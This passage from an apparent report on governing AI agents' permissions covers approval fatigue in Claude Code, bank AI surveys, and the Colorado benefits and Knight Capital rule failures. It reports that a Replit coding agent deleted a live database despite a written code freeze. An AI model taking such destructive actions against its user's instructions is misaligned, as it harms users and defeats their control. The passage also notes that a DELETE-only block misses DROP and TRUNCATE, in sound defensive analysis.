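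Approvers had their own reasons to say yes. Bartsch counted 17 mentions of decisions that nobody had thought through. One interviewee asked, "did somebody actually sit there and think 'Do you need this access?'" Some approvers had no written policy to decide by, and some checked only that the applicant had completed the right training. Refusing could also be unpleasant, because colleagues asked approvers why they were being so difficult.

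Permissions tend to grow partly because an approver who refuses a request hears about it the same day from someone they know, but may never hear about a permission that was too broad. Staff also have little reason to ask for access to be removed when they no longer need it.

The company had two systems for sharing documents, which approved access in different ways. For the older shared folders, staff filled in a form that a line manager and a second person had to approve. For SharePoint sites, they clicked a link that emailed one person in the team that ran the site. Bartsch counted the problems that interviewees linked to each, including the effects of those problems:

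| Mentions linked to | Shared folders (central forms) | SharePoint (local decision) |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure | 59 | 29 |
| The decision itself | 9 | 23 |

Local approval seems to have caused less delay but more doubtful decisions, often made by people who had the job because they were good with computers. The comparison is rough because it is based on counts of remarks and the two systems differed in other ways.

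Suppose the refund agent's $500 limit blocks 40 legitimate refunds a day and a manager takes two days to approve each one. Staff could enter two refunds of $300 by hand, use a supervisor's login, or ask the engineer to raise the limit to $5,000 "for now". Bartsch recommends monitoring workarounds as a sign that something is wrong with the rules or the procedure. To do this, an officer could check each month how many calls the engine refused, how long approvals took and how many refunds staff made outside the agent. A temporary exception should have an end date in the rule, because nobody will complain if it stays in place after it is no longer needed.

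Bartsch warns that the participants may have selected themselves, so his counts don't represent the whole company. The count for password sharing could be too high if frustrated people were keener to take part, or too low if some didn't want to admit it. The explanation of why people share passwords is more reliable than the count, because complaints about slow procedures came up alongside workarounds in different jobs and systems.

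### What surveys reveal about approval at banks

Recent surveys have larger samples but cover the review itself in less detail. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate UK finance. According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a Financial Times story, 80% of the responding firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

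About 100 firms completed the questionnaire, so 2% is roughly two firms. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the true share could be from about 0.2% to 7%. The figure also depends on what each firm means by high autonomy. An agent that can issue any refund under $500 without asking might count as tightly limited at one bank and highly autonomous at another.

In the survey, third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of these outside systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. The question covered AI systems in general, so the answers don't show what anyone reads before approving an agent's permissions. But these figures make it likely that some approvers are working from a supplier's description, which they can't use to check whether the bank's own refund limit is right.

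The clearest figures on accountability come from the 2024 edition of the same survey, conducted before most firms had agents. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84% of firms had an accountable person for their AI framework, and 72% held executive leadership accountable for individual uses. Most firms named at least three accountable people or bodies. This may be a sensible division of work, or each person may assume that another has read the rules.

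Regulators and financial firms disagree about who should be responsible for AI. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators. Among the financial firms, 52% were piloting or using agents. Regulators most often placed primary responsibility on the regulated firm (38%), but only 18% of the industry agreed. Firms more often preferred to decide case by case (35%). A bank that decides case by case still needs to name the responsible person before the agent starts work, because after the agent issues a bad refund, everyone involved has a reason to blame someone else.

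Surveys by companies that sell news, advice or software to banks suggest that arrangements for stopping an agent and testing its controls are weak. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, who argues that a kill switch needs a rehearsed plan for who may use it and when. Grant Thornton's *Banking insights 2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026) lists unclear decision rights as a common reason financial institutions don't test their controls. In Wolters Kluwer's *US Banking AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), 36% of 230 banking professionals chose model governance and validation as the main barrier to expanding AI safely. None of the three results measures how well a bank reviews permissions.

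The figures above don't show which document the approver reads or how often anyone goes back to it. Beth and Sara's "once or twice a year" is still among the more specific answers about frequency, but it refers to door access.

### Checking what firms report about themselves

Firms in the UK survey were describing their controls to their own regulators, so they had a reason to present those controls well. Vague terms also make the answers harder to compare. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise readers to be sceptical of banks' claims of AI adoption, partly because the industry has no clear definition.

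Self-reports are good evidence that a practice exists and of how people understand their jobs. No log file could have shown that Ralf kept the network's policy in his head, or that an approver felt pressure not to refuse a colleague. But respondents can't report errors they never noticed. They can also give true answers that mislead, as Beth and Sara would have done if they had said only that they received a list every month.

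An auditor can learn more by asking for the records of the last three approvals of an agent's rules. Each record should show which version the approver saw, what they asked, and whether anything changed as a result. If no one asked questions in any of the three, the rules might have been excellent, but the auditor would have to read them to find out.

### When people approve 97% of requests

Usage data avoids some of these problems because it records what people did. The best-known figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* discusses an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which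 people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate can't establish that by itself. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous, and two people review them:

| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests approved, of 990 | 970 | 961 |
| Dangerous requests approved, of 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

Telling these reviewers apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

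The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people may do better with their own company's data. Anthropic also published the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August. The 89% doesn't include the harmless commands that the check would have blocked. Still, 13.6% is so low that inattention must explain a good part of the 97%, at least for commands like these.

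The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. This suggests that people engage more with one decision about a whole task than with repeated requests to run commands. The figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous plans, because they may reject a plan after changing their minds or because they want a different design.

Frequent requests also led people to widen the rules, much as slow forms did in Bartsch's company. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some commands without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allowed any command and another 43% whose rules were practically as broad. A rule that allows every Python program permits almost anything, though it sounds specific. A compliance officer who sees such a rule should ask what the permitted program could do, because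 that is hard to tell from its name.

Under the retailer's policy, the manager who approves refunds above $500 is in a similar position to these users. If the agent sends 60 requests a day, the manager may approve the last ones without reading them, and the log will still record a named human approval for each. Raising the limit would give the manager fewer requests to read, but more money would be refunded without anyone checking. The retailer could instead have the engine refuse the plainly unacceptable refunds, so that the manager sees only the cases that need judgement.

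The compliance officer who approves the rules makes far fewer decisions, so fatigue matters less, but a record of approving every file would be just as hard to interpret. To test whether officers notice errors, the organisation could occasionally plant a fault in a draft, such as a missing limit on repeat refunds, and keep that draft where it can't reach the live engine. A few correct results wouldn't show that any one officer is reliable, so the organisation should pool the results across reviewers.

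## Case reports of written rules that were wrongly coded or never enforced

The three cases below involve real errors rather than faults planted to test reviewers. In each one, software did not follow a written rule or limit, and most of the people affected learned this from the resulting damage. The first two cases predate AI agents, but auditors and regulators have documented them in far more detail than the third.

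### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

On September 1, 2004, Colorado replaced six old computer systems with the Colorado Benefits Management System (CBMS), which determined who qualified for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and several other programmes. The design resembles an agent's policy engine. A contractor, EDS, built the software that applied the rules, and programmers employed by the state wrote the rules in decision tables, which pair each set of conditions with the action to take.

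The legal scholar Danielle Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), used the state's own notes on each software release to trace what went wrong. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules into the system. These are five of them:

| Who was affected | What the law provided | What CBMS did | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with breast or cervical cancer | No basis for the income and asset limits that CBMS used | Refused Medicaid to patients above those limits | March 2007 |
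| Pregnant women | Medicaid, wherever they were living | Refused women who were "not in an approved facility" | February 2005 |
| People with a drug conviction | Food stamps, unless the court found that they had misused food stamps | Ended their food stamps | February 2007 |
| College students | Food stamps only with at least 20 hours of work a week | Gave food stamps to students who worked less | July 2005 |
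| Households with a phone bill | The bill counts as an expense | Refused to count it | April 2005 |

The coded rules for cancer and pregnancy each included a condition that appears nowhere in the law, while the rules for students and for people with drug convictions each left one out. Without the 20-hour condition, CBMS paid students it should have refused, and without the test for misuse, it refused people with drug convictions it should have paid. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a dropped condition made a rule more generous, because the effect depends on whether the condition limited a permission or a prohibition.

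Citron attributes some of these errors to the programmers who wrote the tables. They seldom know benefits law, and they prefer yes-or-no questions because those are easy to code. She gives the example of a federal rule that limits unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps. The rule has six exceptions, which refer to other exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed CBMS in 2005 and also attributed the incorrect rules partly to programmers misreading policy. It counted 175 defects in the Medicaid table alone.

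### The counties' warning before the launch

The heads of the state's human services and health care departments chaired the committee that oversaw the project. McCubbrey and Fukami (2005), in *Colorado Benefits Management System*, describe them as managers with no background in information technology. The paper is a teaching case for business students and dramatises the officials' final discussion, but it also reprints the letter they had before them.

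Four counties had just finished a two-week pilot. On August 13, less than three weeks before the launch, their directors of human services wrote to the two officials to oppose it. The pilot had used two sets of test cases:

| Test cases written by | Accuracy in the pilot | Accuracy promised before launch |
|---|---|---|
| The state | 94% | 98–99% |
| The counties | 63% | 98–99% |

The state's programmers had also written the decision tables. The letter doesn't explain why the two results differed, and the counties may have chosen harder cases. But county staff dealt with applicants every day and knew which circumstances came up, which is a good reason to have compliance staff write the test cases for an agent's rules. Even at the promised 98% accuracy, the system could still have made mistakes for nearly 12,000 of its about 596,000 clients.

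The counties listed more than 107 unresolved problems that they classed as catastrophic or disabling. They also pointed out that even if the project team fixed everything in time, nobody could test the repairs before they affected clients.

Most of the project's technical staff told the two officials that the counties were overreacting. EDS attributed the objections to fear of change. The legislature's budget committee had refused more money or time. The state had a plan to go back to the old systems within 60 days, and the launch went ahead.

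The counties had two elements of what bank supervisors call "effective challenge", expertise and independence, but they lacked the standing to stop the launch. The state had also paid an outside firm, Maximus, to verify the work. Maximus's final report, in January 2004, described many defects in the decision tables and "significant doubt" about the state's ability to manage them. Its contract then ended, and nobody found the money to extend it for the last eight months before the launch.

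So the review that could have caught many of these errors did take place, and it produced a figure anyone could understand. But the letter gives only totals, not individual rules, so it is unclear whether the pilot included a cancer patient or a student. To find those errors reliably, someone who knew the law would have had to check the tables line by line, and Citron found that EDS hadn't tested the coded rules for policy mistakes.

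### Why caseworkers did not stop the errors

CBMS only recommended decisions, and a county caseworker reviewed each one and made it final. Many organisations would now call this arrangement a human in the loop. The system still produced up to 11,000 errors a month. A state audit in April 2006 found at least one error in 72% of sampled food stamp applications and 41% of sampled Medicaid cases.

Citron's explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because caseworkers noticed many of the problems. Fukami and McCubbrey (2011), in *Colorado Benefits Management System (C)*, report that the workarounds eventually ran to more than 5,900 pages. According to Citron, some staff entered fictitious data to get round the system's errors. This may have helped their clients, but it made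 the records false, so an auditor who later checked such a case against the law would have been relying on invented facts.

Caseworkers were also short of time. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Electronic Benefits Transfer System* (2008) attributes backlogs to the complexity of CBMS, which had about 60 screens for a single food stamp case. To meet a 30-day deadline, county staff issued benefits without properly establishing eligibility.

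Federal officials watching payment totals noticed a jump in food stamp payments within a month of the launch. They later identified $11.1 million in excess payments for the 2005 fiscal year, and Colorado had to repay $10,864,345. Some of the excess came from design flaws in CBMS and some from staff entering the wrong data, so the figure doesn't measure coding errors alone. Programming errors also caused the system to claim money back from households for the wrong months. By September 2007, staff in two counties had almost 17,000 possible claims to check, and each took hours.

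Known errors were not always fixed quickly. A newspaper reported the cancer rule in May 2005, and the state corrected it almost two years later. In 2011, federal reviewers found that CBMS was not programmed to deny or end Medicaid for people who didn't qualify (Associated Press, *CO Medicaid system plagued by delays*, 2011). Changing the rules is still expensive. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) puts the cost of updating the system for new federal requirements at about $60 million. An organisation choosing a policy engine should ask how long it takes to correct a rule after a reviewer finds an error.

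### Knight Capital's $2 million limit

Knight Capital was a broker whose trades made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in unusual detail how the firm lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

The trouble began in a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. An order for 1,000 shares might go out as ten orders for 100. The failure took nine years to assemble:

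1. In 2003, Knight stopped using a feature of this program called Power Peg but left its code in place.
2. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete. They didn't test Power Peg again, and it could no longer tell when to stop.
3. In July 2012, engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check.

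When the market opened on August 1, the new setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. It sent millions of small orders in response to 212 customer orders, which led to 4 million trades in 45 minutes. By mistake, Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares and had sold another $3.15 billion.

Knight had set a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unexplained trades collected. But no software connected that limit to the program that sent the orders, so nothing happened when the account exceeded it. Knight relied on people to watch a screen that showed positions only after the trades had taken place, raised no alarm and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the position growing that morning but couldn't quickly tell where it came from.

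A policy engine in log-only mode gives the same kind of protection, which works only if somebody is watching, knows the limit and can stop the agent. Knight had no procedure for stopping its program. Its engineers tried to repair the program while it was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which switched on Power Peg there too.

### What Knight's reviewers looked at

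Several groups at Knight had reviewed the firm's controls in the year before the loss, because the SEC's market access rule required it:

| When | Review | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | Compliance, business and technology staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked | Whether the order program could malfunction, and whether the monitoring screen could stop an order |
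| From August 2011 | Staff followed written procedures for regular reviews | Firm-wide limits and duplicate orders; staff also disagreed about whether some procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed |
| October 2011 | Knight responded to a $7.5 million loss caused by leftover test data | Whether other systems could send erroneous orders |
| March 2012 | The chief executive signed the annual certification | Whether the controls complied with the rule |

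The first review concluded that Knight complied. It started from the controls the firm already had, which is a poor way to find missing ones, and access reviews have the same weakness. The compliance department's written description of the controls also had gaps, omitting one important trading desk until July 2012, a month before the loss. Reviewers had to spend much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate anything.

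The chief executive's certificate stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but the rule required a statement that the controls and procedures did comply. According to the SEC, this was a drafting mistake. The chief executive didn't notice it and believed that he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar mistake, also believing that the firm complied. All nine misread statements that were written in English rather than code, though better wording would not have stopped any of the orders on August 1.

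The SEC believes that a simple double-check of the eighth server could have prevented the whole episode, although a second technician might have missed the problem too. The compliance department could have helped at least as much by asking, "When this account reaches $2 million, what stops the next order?" Asking this required no knowledge of the code, and the answer would have been that nothing did. The SEC also suggests comparing the orders that left the program with those that had entered it. For the retailer's agent, the equivalent would be a check that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid. This check would work whatever had caused the extra refunds, including a fault that no reviewer had imagined.

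The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the charges, a small sum beside the trading loss.

### A code freeze that existed only in the prompt

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. By his account on social media, he had repeatedly told the agent in writing to make no further changes without his permission (a "code freeze"). The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, including records on more than a thousand executives. Lemkin later recovered the data.

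Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion in public posts. He said that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. The public record consists mainly of these posts and Lemkin's screenshots, which are much weaker evidence than the SEC's order. But both sides agree that the freeze was an instruction to the model and that the agent still had working access to the live database.

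Nobody had approved the freeze as a control, because Lemkin was both its author and the person relying on it.

An enforceable version takes some care to write. If the agent can send any command to the database, an engineer might write a forbid rule for commands containing the word `DELETE`. That rule would not stop `DROP`, which can remove a whole table, or `TRUNCATE`, which empties one. Masad's remedy of separate databases is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising every harmful command.

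To test whether software enforces a freeze, the engineer should use the agent's login to send a delete command directly to a copy of the database during the freeze. If the copy is deleted, the freeze isn't enforced, however often the agent has respected it. Asking the agent to delete something can mislead, because a well-behaved model will probably decline, and its refusal won't show the officer whether any software would have blocked the command.

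### How common such failures are

Citron describes similar errors outside Colorado. Lawyers in California alleged that a benefits system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had missed an annual review that the law didn't require. In Texas, auditors found wrong food stamp decisions in four of six test cases. Florida's online form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, so relatives who were entitled to apply could not. These cases show that Colorado was not an isolated case, but they can't show how common such errors are, because Citron was writing about failures and chose systems that had failed. Her count of nine hundred wrong rules doesn't give an error rate either, since that would also require the number of rules that were right.

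Cases also become public for reasons unrelated to how often such errors happen. Colorado's errors led to a lawsuit and a federal bill, and Knight's moved the prices of dozens of stocks. Citron suspects that less dramatic errors are more likely to stay hidden, and may be more dangerous because of it. A refund agent that wrongly turns down one customer in 500 is unlikely to attract attention from a regulator or a journalist.

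Successful reviews are even harder to find. When a compliance officer asks about `< 500` and an engineer changes it to `<= 500` before launch, the only trace is a corrected line in a file. No loss occurs, so nobody investigates, and a collection of case reports will contain many failed reviews and hardly any successful ones.

An organisation can collect the missing figures for its own agents by recording every error in their rules, who found it, and whether they found it before or after launch. If reviewers found 18 errors before launch and two more appeared afterwards, review caught at most 90% of them. The true share could be lower, because there may be errors that no customer's case has triggered yet.
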